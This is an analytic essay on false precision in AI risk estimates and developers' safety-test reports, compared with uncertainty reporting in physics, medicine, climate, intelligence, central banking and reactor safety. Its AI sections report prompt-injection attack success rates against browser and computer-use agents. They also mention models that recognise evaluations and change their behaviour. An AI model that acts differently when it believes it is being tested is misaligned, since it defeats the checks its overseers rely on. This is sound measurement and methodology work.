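Some prominent statements from 2026 contain no precise number. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction from AI within a decade at above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026).

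"Above 10%" has no spurious digits, and it rules out both of the tournament's medians (although those were for 2100, a much longer period). It may also be precise enough for making decisions, since even Narayanan and Kapoor write that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority. But it is consistent with both 11% and 90%, and a reader can't tell whether 10% is Hubinger's lowest plausible figure or just below his best guess. Carlsmith's revised estimate has the same problem. A bound is also no easier to justify than a point estimate, because it requires a reason to exclude every lower value.

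Christiano's statement gives a nearer date and a different outcome, since an AI takeover need not kill everyone. It describes the probability only as "high", a word people interpret very differently, especially when the outcome is so bad that even a small chance of it would alarm most people. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% over a decade would be about 3% over three years. Someone could reasonably call a 3% chance of losing control of the world high, and if Christiano means that, he and Hubinger may roughly agree. If he means 50%, their estimates may differ by more than a factor of ten.

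## Safety test results in developers' model reports

Before releasing a model, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI test whether it could help people cause serious harm. They compare the results with capability thresholds, apply stricter safeguards if the model crosses one, and publish the results in model reports, also called system cards. When a result is close to a threshold, a few points on one test could change which safeguards the model gets.

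### An uplift trial with about nine people per group

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One test for this level is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use biological weapons. Anthropic ran an uplift trial, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

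| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic's threat analysis treated uplift of 2.8× or less as an acceptable risk and 5× or more as a significant additional risk.

Human uplift trials are rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with one. Anthropic runs them because a quiz score doesn't show whether a model's knowledge would help a person more than the internet already does.

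The second decimal of 2.53 is spurious even if we ignore sampling error. Dividing 63 by 25 gives 2.52, so Anthropic presumably used unrounded scores, and scores that round to 63% and 25% could give any ratio from 2.45 to 2.59. The error terms matter far more than rounding, but Anthropic's account of the trial does not define the "±". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard, mention this trial as one whose value may be limited if outsiders cannot scrutinize its methods.

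The errors of a ratio are lopsided, so analysts usually compute its interval on a logarithmic scale:

standard error of log(ratio) = √( (s₁/m₁)² + (s₀/m₀)² )

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average scores with and without the model, and s₁ and s₀ are their standard errors. If 13 points is the half-width of a 95% interval, each standard error is 13/1.96, or 6.6 points. That is about 11% of 63 and 27% of 25, which combine to 0.285. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.56, and e^0.56 is 1.75, so the interval runs from 2.52 divided by 1.75 to 2.52 multiplied by 1.75. Other meanings of "±" give different intervals:

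| Meaning of "± 13%" | 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift | Includes 2.8×? | Includes 5×? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4× to 4.4× | Yes | No |
| Standard error | 0.8× to 7.5× | Yes | Yes |
| Standard deviation of individual scores, with nine people per group | 1.7× to 3.6× | Yes | No |

The widest interval is unlikely to be the right one. With nine people per group, a standard error of 13 points would mean individual scores had a standard deviation of 39 points. Scores between 0 and 100% that average 25% could vary that much only if nearly everyone scored close to 0 or 100%. Anthropic reports that every participant hit critical failures, which makes scores near 100% hard to believe.

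The trial could not show that Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8×. If one of the ten people in the control group had scored 25 percentage points lower, the ratio would have risen to 2.8. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting uplift of 5×. The control group averaged 25%, so perfect scores from everyone who used Opus 4 would have given a ratio of only 4.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because 13 points is a much larger fraction of 25 than of 63. If the 13 points are a 95% margin of error, quadrupling the size of the control group alone would narrow the interval to between 1.8× and 3.5×, while quadrupling the Opus 4 group alone would barely change it. Anthropic would have needed about 250 people in each group to distinguish 2.52× from 2.8×.

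On the same reading, Sonnet 4's interval runs from about 0.9× to 3.0×, which includes both no uplift and the 2.8× limit. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar. The trial alone doesn't support that conclusion, especially since participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. The trial gives better evidence that Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4 did. The difference between those two groups is 21 points, with an interval from 4 to 38, and it doesn't depend on the noisy control group.

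Anthropic says it does not know how uplift on a written plan translates into real-world uplift, and testing more participants would not settle this. It considers text-based trials much weaker proxies for real scenarios, which also involve hands-on skill, materials and persistence, but it applied a similar threshold to them to be conservative.

Ratios from different trials are hard to compare for the same reason. In an April 2026 virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for "agentic" Mythos Preview, according to *Section 2*, a summary of that model's report. The ratio is again 2.5, but the tasks were different, so the equal ratios do not show that the two models pose the same risk.

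### No failures in 300 trials

Many safety tests count failures, so the best possible result is zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. It includes a test with 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests about elections. Without a system prompt, the model handled 99.67% ± 0.66% of the harmful requests safely, which is all but one. It refused 0% of the harmless ones, and that figure has no "±".

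The 0.66 is about the margin that the normal formula gives for one failure in 300. With no failures, the formula gives a margin of zero, as it does for a perfect benchmark score, so a reader could easily think the perfect result is certain.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 trials the bound is 1%, since a model that fails once in 100 requests would still have a 4.9% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure. One failure in 300 raises the bound only to about 1.6%. (These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval for zero failures would extend to about 3.7/n.)

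A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million requests. A developer would need about 30,000 independent trials with no failures to support the claim that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests.

Independent trials are hard to achieve. If someone put a single prompt to a model 30,000 times and saw no failures, the result would be evidence about that prompt only. Anthropic's test of AI agents that use a web browser falls between that case and fully independent trials. In each of 110 scenarios, the agent encountered a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads. Anthropic ran each scenario 10 times, and with its strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attacks succeeded.

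If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 3/1,100, or 0.3%. If all ten attempts in a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 110 independent trials and the bound would be 2.7%. Results without the safeguards help narrow this range. In those tests, 29 attacks succeeded, all in 10 scenarios, whereas independent successes would have been spread over about 26. The correction used for clustered benchmark questions makes the 1,100 attempts equivalent to about 150 to 400 independent ones, depending on how the 29 successes were divided among the 10 scenarios. If successful attacks cluster in the same way with the safeguards on, the bound is between 0.8% and 2%.

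This calculation is possible because Anthropic publishes both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios affected. In a similar test in which agents operate a computer, 2 of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 5 against Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic writes that noise could account for the difference.

Even a correct bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. In a coding test with 40 scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 when one layer of safeguards was off. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on the same scenarios. The hundredths in these rates are meaningless as estimates of the danger from real attackers, because their skill could change the rate sixfold.

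Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43% of transcripts from a behavioural audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If it makes a model more careful, the rate of unsafe behaviour could be zero in testing but much higher in use, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

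### Error bars in the 2026 reports

Anthropic's September report gives intervals for many results but not all. It lists the refusal rate for malicious computer tasks as 85.71%, with no interval. The test has 112 tasks, so that is 96 refusals, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 6.5 points. Many tables show the best score in bold, with a note that this ignores the margin of error. The report puts the model at 161.98 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00. The decimals in the score are unnecessary when the interval is almost 11 points wide, but readers can see this because the report includes the interval.

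When Anthropic updated the software for its version of a virology test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the changes meaningful for its threshold decision, and both models scored far above the experts' average of 0.22.

OpenAI (2026) also states an important part of its uncertainty in words, warning in its September system card for GPT-6 Astra that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This warning covers differences between tests and real use, which no statistical margin does, but readers can't tell from it how high a failure rate the tests could have missed. Later that month, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix, so readers can see whether the choice of version affects the results.

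### Decisions close to a threshold

Anthropic gave Opus 4 ASL-3 protections even though the model's measured uplift of 2.53× was below the company's limit of 2.8×, explaining that the result was too close to rule out the need for them. The other evidence was mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other when it had five attempts. It beat experts on 17 of 33 written questions, short of the threshold of 27, though Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model saw a substantially increased risk in some areas but also critical errors.

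Developers can therefore argue that a spurious decimal does little harm, because they do not base the decision on any single score. Experts weigh many kinds of evidence, and if they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, the company acts as if it has. This is a good defence of the Opus 4 decision. An uplift of 2.4× or 2.7× would probably have led to the same safeguards, and the trial's interval also supports them because it extends well above 2.8×.

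OpenAI followed a similar course with its highest threshold for cyberattacks, which it calls Critical. In August 2026 it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" capabilities at this level. By September 3, when it released GPT-6 Astra, it had decided that the model met the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions as a result.

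OpenAI defines the Critical threshold in words, without a number. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. This wording avoids the false exactness of 2.8×, but people can disagree about how many systems are "many", and outsiders can't calculate how close a model came to the threshold.

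Anthropic now also states its main thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in words. In the September report, Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic training to produce known weapons, so it treats the model as if it could. It judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. It still gave Mythos 5.1 more safeguards in biology than it gave weaker models such as Opus 5.

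This judgement relied heavily on a few experts, who disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemistry experts gave the model's help a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it a 0. That disagreement is far larger than any error from rounding a benchmark score. Many more experts would have to rate the model to show whether the 0 was a fluke.

Running many tests also helps less if they share a fault. For several of these tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its harmlessness training removed. Anthropic found that this version occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, which can lower several scores at once. Other tests have become too easy. Epoch AI found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had rapidly saturated, meaning models score near the maximum. A saturated test can no longer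 rule out a danger, and it shows little about how much more dangerous one model is than another.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run deceptive influence campaigns on social media. With its harmlessness training reduced, the model had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range for the higher of two risk tiers. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the scores were near the test's maximum and the targets were simulated users. Those are sound reasons for doubt, and the fully trained model refused the tasks. But in 2025, a doubtful result below a limit was enough for Anthropic to apply the stricter level. This time, Anthropic did not conclude that the model had reached the higher tier, even though its scores were within that tier's range.

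Outsiders can do little to check such judgements when the evidence is confidential. Anthropic's redactions on research speed also cover many of the measures it used in September to conclude that it had not crossed its twofold threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, strongly disputes the judgement Anthropic made about the same threshold in its November report.

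## How other fields report uncertain numbers

Physicists, doctors, climate scientists, intelligence analysts, central bankers and nuclear regulators all publish figures based on limited data and a good deal of judgement. Each group has rules for reporting these figures, and researchers have tested some of the rules on readers or against later events.

### Measurement

JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known by its subtitle, *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, sorts sources of error by how someone estimated them. Type A estimates come from statistics on repeated readings. Type B estimates come from anything else, such as a manufacturer's specification or a technician's judgement. Laboratories express both kinds as standard deviations and, if the errors are independent, combine them in one "uncertainty budget":

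combined uncertainty = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

Suppose a technician takes 16 readings of a room's temperature, with a standard deviation of 0.12 °C. The standard error of their average is 0.12/√16, or 0.03 °C. The manufacturer guarantees that the thermometer is accurate to within 0.07 °C. If every error within that limit is equally likely, the standard deviation of that error is 0.07/√3, or 0.04 °C. The combined uncertainty is √(0.03² + 0.04²), or 0.05 °C. Laboratories usually double this to get a range with roughly 95% coverage, so they would report an average of 21.3472 °C as 21.35 ± 0.10 °C.

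The uncertainty budget keeps the laboratory from overstating its precision when it has a lot of data. With 1,600 readings, the error from scatter would fall to 0.003 °C, but the manufacturer's limit would keep the combined uncertainty at 0.04 °C. A laboratory that ignored that limit would report ±0.006 °C. A benchmark's interval similarly shrinks with more questions, even though the grader's errors remain.

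The guide, much like NIST, advises reporting the uncertainty to at most two significant digits. Transmille's *ProCal Uncertainty Rounding Rules* (2023) notes that people interpret this advice in several ways, partly because the guide sometimes allows rounding up instead of to the nearest digit.

Particle physicists have a more exact rule. It comes from the Particle Data Group, which compiles the standard tables of particle properties, and STAR's *Significant digits for HepData table*, a page of instructions from an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, quotes it:

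| First three digits of the error | How to round the error |
|---|---|
| 100 to 354 | Keep two digits |
| 355 to 949 | Keep one digit |
| 950 to 999 | Round up to 1000 and keep two digits |

The measured value then gets as many decimal places as the rounded error. A value of 0.279008 with an error of 0.0123261 becomes 0.279 ± 0.012, because the error's first three significant digits, 123, fall in the top row. With an error of 0.000766, the same value becomes 0.2790 ± 0.0008.

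The odd cut-offs limit how much rounding can change an error. Rounding an error of 0.0149 to one digit would give 0.01, a third too small, but under the group's rule no error changes by more than about 13%. STAR's one departure from the rule is to let the smaller error set the number of digits when a result has separate statistical and systematic errors, so the value can have a digit more than its total error supports. The extra digit is reasonable for HepData, an archive whose users put the values into further calculations.

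Matching the number of digits to the stated error does not help if the stated error is wrong. Even physicists, with good instruments and a strong tradition of error analysis, have left sources of error out of their stated uncertainties. In 1986 Henrion and Fischhoff compared published measurements of physical constants with later, better values. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties were outside their 98% intervals, where only 2% should have been. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, between 7% and 57% were outside, with a median of 14%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the actual errors were typically 1.3 times as large as stated where 7% of estimates fell outside, 1.6 times where 14% did and four times where 57% did.

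### Medicine

Under reporting standards for medical trials, researchers should give the size of an effect with a confidence interval, because a doctor can't tell from "statistically significant" how much a treatment helps. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients die on an old treatment and 40 of 1,000 on a new one. That is 20 fewer deaths per 1,000, with a 95% interval of 1 to 39 fewer, so the new treatment probably saves lives, but perhaps very few.

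That interval covers only chance differences in which patients ended up in which group. Many panels that write treatment guidelines account for other sources of doubt with GRADE, a system for rating their certainty in the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Panels lower the rating if the studies were badly run, had conflicting results, tested different patients from those the guideline is for, or have wide intervals, or if unfavourable studies seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large.

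If all the patients in the example were under 50 and the guideline was for people over 70, the panel might lower its rating to moderate and leave the interval of 1 to 39 unchanged. No formula converts a difference in age into deaths per 1,000, so a panel that widened the interval would be making up the extra width. The rating and the interval are not fully separate, though, because a wide interval also lowers the rating, so sampling error affects both.

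Early GRADE guidance defined evidence as high-quality if further research was very unlikely to overturn it, which is close to what Lewis calls resilience. Researchers can test such ratings by checking how often later, larger trials change the estimates.

Words convey the size of a risk much less reliably than numbers do. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people on average took "rare" to mean a 10% risk. On European drug labels, a rare side effect is one that affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, so a patient who read the label that way would overestimate the risk at least a hundredfold. Interpretations also varied widely between people, so no single correction would fix the problem.

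### Climate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses words for probabilities but gives each one a numerical range. These are the main terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
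| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Authors can therefore express high confidence in a finding even with no basis for a probability, for example when several lines of evidence point to the same trend but nobody can estimate its size well.

Budescu and colleagues tested how well readers understand the IPCC's likelihood terms. They showed people eight sentences from IPCC reports, such as one calling it very likely that heat waves would keep becoming more frequent, and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 27% of the answers were consistent with the official scale when it was behind a link, which participants opened about one time in eight. Printing the range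 in brackets after the term raised the figure to 40%.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarizes several of these experiments. Readers systematically took high probabilities to be lower than intended and low ones to be higher, and some ranked the terms in the wrong order. Readers can therefore mistake a finding that the IPCC considers nearly certain for an open question.

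The scale itself may cause some of the confusion. "Likely" officially covers everything from 66% to 100%, but a reader who knows that the IPCC has a stronger term for anything above 90% could sensibly take "likely" to stop there. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* sets out the IPCC's scale next to EFSA's, whose terms don't overlap: "likely" means 66–90%, "very likely" 90–95%, "extremely likely" 95–99% and "almost certain" 99–100%. Removing the overlap can't help with another cause that Budescu and colleagues proposed, that readers' political views affect how they interpret statements about the climate.

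### Intelligence

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), they put its chance of success at about 30%, but their report to President Kennedy said only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report said afterwards that he had expected people to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable, and later resented that his advisers had not expressed their doubts more clearly.

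US intelligence agencies now have to use a standard set of terms. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203, defines seven:

- almost no chance: 1–5%
- very unlikely: 5–20%
- unlikely: 20–45%
- roughly even chance: 45–55%
- likely: 55–80%
- very likely: 80–95%
- almost certain: 95–99%

The probability bands that American intelligence analysts use for terms like "likely" don't overlap, but they differ from the IPCC's. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the intelligence scale but not on the IPCC's.

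Wintle and colleagues tested this scale on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Participants read sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest and highest probability the authors could have meant. The researchers measured how far each answer overlapped with the official band. For example, the official band for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. An answer of 1–15% shares 10 points with that band, and the two ranges together cover 19 points, so the answer scores 10/19, or 53%.

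The average score was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the band followed them in brackets. A link to the scale, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made little difference. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed the box.

The scores make readers look more confused than they were. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 85–90% has understood it correctly but scores 33%, because the official band is three times as wide. Printing the numbers still helps when understanding is measured in other ways. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of the same data, also describes an experiment on NATO's scale with 1,202 people. By several measures, they understood the intended probability better when they saw a numerical range, with or without a word beside it.

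Many analysts prefer words because they think numbers give an illusion of rigour. That is a good objection to "63%" but a weak one to "55–80%", because the directive defines "likely" as that same range. The directive's bands may even be too coarse, since forecasts became less accurate when Friedman and colleagues sorted them into seven bins.

The directive also requires analysts to explain their confidence in the basis for a judgement, and forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Confidence levels have worked badly in practice. A US National Intelligence University (NIU) research note, written in 2019 and released in 2024, found that agencies had never agreed on what the levels meant. All of them gave most weight to source quality, but only some also considered how hard the question was, how many assumptions the analysts had made, or whether someone might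 be deceiving them. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and officials who read the reports were confused.

NIU also questions whether the two scales can be kept apart. In its example, an analyst writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, then expresses low confidence in that judgement in a separate sentence. This follows the rule but makes no sense, because an analyst with poor evidence should not be almost certain. GRADE avoids some of this trouble by giving every panel the same published reasons for lowering a rating. Shared criteria are not always enough, however. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes a study in which individual raters applied the US standards for intelligence reports inconsistently, and only groups of three or more rated a report reliably.

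According to a history published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages into two of its main lines of reports in January 1976, along with letters to show its confidence in the sources. The agency later dropped the experiment.

There is good evidence that intelligence analysts can judge probabilities well. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events occurred about as often as the analysts had predicted, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, whereas Henrion and Fischhoff found overconfidence among physicists.

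### Central banking

For nearly three decades, the fan chart was the Bank of England's best-known way of showing uncertainty. A *Financial Times* article reposted by Today in the Markets dates the first fan charts to 1996. A fan chart shows past inflation as a single line, which spreads into shaded bands where the forecast begins. The bands are darkest in the middle and widen with time, because the Bank knows less about inflation in two years than in two months. The committee that sets interest rates judged that inflation had a 90% chance of staying within the shaded area.

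In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at the Bank's request, after it had failed to foresee a lasting rise in inflation. He concluded that fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations", that the public paid them little attention and that the Bank should abolish them, as MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reports. He also wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and regularly publish alternative scenarios showing how the economy might develop under different assumptions and how the Bank might respond. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* notes that he did not ask the Bank to publish its own forecast of interest rates.

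The Bank of England accepted all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. He had advised staff to draw attention to large errors and their causes, and in January 2026 the Bank responded by publishing a *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which reviews how its past forecasts performed. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) still included a central projection alongside its scenarios. The April report had three scenarios and no central forecast, as Alan Taylor, a member of the rate-setting committee, pointed out in his speech *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). Former committee members told Central Banking that scenarios suit such uncertain times (*BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*).

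Without a central line, nobody can quote the Bank's forecast for inflation in 2028 to a tenth of a point and leave out the uncertainty. But if the scenarios come without probabilities, readers lose information that the fan chart gave them. A household deciding whether to fix its mortgage rate needs to know whether high inflation is very unlikely or as likely as not, and it can't learn that from a chart with three lines. There will also be less to score in future evaluation reports, because a scenario is wrong only if its assumptions come true and its predictions do not.

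### Reactor safety

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American commercial reactors of the type it covered had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record supports only an upper bound of 1.5% a year, or about 1 in 70, so the much smaller figure came almost entirely from calculation.

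The analysts used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with one of those systems failing and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Pumps and valves break often enough for engineers to estimate their failure rates. The analysts could multiply and add these rates to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened.

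Multiplying the failure rates of individual parts can understate the risk, because parts can fail together. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. If one in ten of each pump's failures comes from something that disables both, such as a fire or a repeated maintenance error, both fail about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often.

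The study's executive summary estimated that a person living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year. For 100 reactors, it put the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many people in an American city. Notes under its graphs gave the uncertainty in the probabilities as a factor of 5 either way.

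A congressman's misgivings about the summary led the commission to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much. They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause. Some of the errors made reactors look too dangerous, such as giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant had done during a fire.

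The group was especially critical of the summary, by far the most widely read part of the study, for not emphasizing these uncertainties enough. In January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It told its staff to send out the study only with a copy of the review, and to mention the wide uncertainty whenever they compared the study's overall results with other risks.

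An industry reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, disagreed about the direction of the error, concluding that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. It agreed that the study's error bars were too small and put the factor at 13.

The NRC kept the method, which Lewis and colleagues had judged sound and wanted it to use more. Its staff could still use it to compare designs and rank types of accident, because many of the errors in an absolute probability affect both sides of a comparison and partly cancel out. The study had ranked small leaks and human error among the main contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect this. Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread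 the situation, and part of the core melted.

Later studies also report absolute probabilities differently. In a 1990 study of five plants, the NRC gives the frequency of core damage as a probability distribution, whose middle 90% spans a factor of 10 to 100. For the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, the median is around 1 in a million per year, but the top of that range is above 1 in 100,000. Readers can compare a plant with a safety limit by checking how much of its distribution is below the limit. Experts could not agree on the earthquake hazard, so the NRC reports results from two rival estimates side by side.

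The same study advises caution about any figure below 1 in 100,000 per year, because at that level events the analysts left out may matter more than those they included. In newer guidance, the NRC calls this completeness uncertainty and has analysts treat it separately from doubts about the inputs and the model. The agency also combines the calculated probabilities with engineers' judgement instead of deciding on the probabilities alone. In August 2026 it revised its trial guidance on such assessments for newer types of reactor, in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026).

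### When there are no outcomes to check

Only repeated outcomes can show whether a probability or the width of an interval is right. Henrion and Fischhoff could test physicists' intervals because other physicists had remeasured the same constants, and Mandel and Barnes had more than a thousand resolved forecasts. The Bank of England's fan charts are harder to test. Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, so 28 years of charts give only about 28 independent tests. A correct 90% band would miss six or more of the 28 outcomes about 5% of the time, so six misses would be reasonable grounds for suspicion. But a band that covered only 80% would miss that many only about half the time.

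Supporting a core-melt rate below 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years for 100 reactors. An accident is easier to learn from, but Three Mile Island was evidence that the study's estimate was too low, not proof. In the roughly 400 reactor-years the United States had accumulated by 1979, the estimate implies a 2% chance of a melt, and the top of the study's stated range implies 10%. The IPCC's probabilities for the end of this century are also hard to check, since nobody can score them in time to use the results.

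Other conventions are useful even if the outcome is never observed. Anyone can check whether a result has more digits than its error allows, whether an uncertainty budget leaves out error from the instrument, or whether a panel has given its reasons for a low GRADE rating. Experts can also compare two reactor designs, or list what an analysis omits, without waiting for an accident. These checks can show that someone has overstated how well they know a probability, though not that the probability is correct. Before any American commercial reactor had melted down, Lewis and colleagues examined WASH-1400's data and statistics and found its error bands too narrow.

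## What precise numbers do to readers and to policy

People often prefer a narrow range that misses the correct answer to a wide one that contains it. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes three studies in which participants ranked estimates. One pair of estimates put the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987 at 140–150 and 50–300. Participants knew that the correct answer was 159, which only the wide range contained, but 90% of them thought the narrow range was better.

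Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, explain this as a trade-off. People want an estimate to be accurate, but they also want it to be informative, and they will accept some error to get a narrower range. The two researchers measure the error relative to the precision that the estimate claims:

normalized error = (true value − midpoint) / width

For the range 140–150 this is 14/10, or 1.4, and for 50–300 it is −16/250, or about −0.06. By this measure the wide range is far more accurate, so participants must have put a lot of weight on informativeness. Preferring the narrow range still makes some sense, because its midpoint was 14 away from the truth and the wide range's was 16 away, so someone who needed a single number would have done slightly better with the narrow one.

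Someone reading a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive can see at once how informative it is, but may wait years to find out whether it is accurate. Yaniv and Foster suggest that such delays encourage people to give overly precise estimates. In their 1997 paper, 43 people gave ranges that they were supposed to be 95% sure of, and only 43% of the ranges contained the truth. The median participant's ranges would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a discussion on LessWrong, defends giving such narrow ranges as a habit that usually serves people well, because listeners want informative guesses, but anyone who takes the ranges as 95% intervals will be badly misled.

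Units also affect how accurate people expect an estimate to be. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) told people how long a project would take and asked for the earliest and latest dates it might finish. People gave a wider window for "1 year" than for the same length of time in finer units. If readers treat AI figures the same way, they will expect "4 hours 49 minutes" to be accurate to within minutes. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* describes surveys in which people who saw figures such as "58.4 million" in news quotes generally preferred only two or three leading digits.

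### Numbers and caution

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested intelligence analysts' fear that numbers give an illusion of rigor. They ran experiments on 407 national security officials, mostly military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. If the fear is justified, numbers should make people more willing to take risks and less willing to wait for more information.

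In one experiment, participants read fictional proposals, such as a plan to rescue hostages, with the chances given either in words, such as "likely", or as percentages, such as 65%. The percentages made people more cautious. Among online participants, they lowered average support for the proposals by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. Among 199 officials, support for the hostage rescue was 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting was 4.11 with percentages and 3.14 with words. Among another 208 officials, the average difference in support was only 0.10 points and could have been due to chance.

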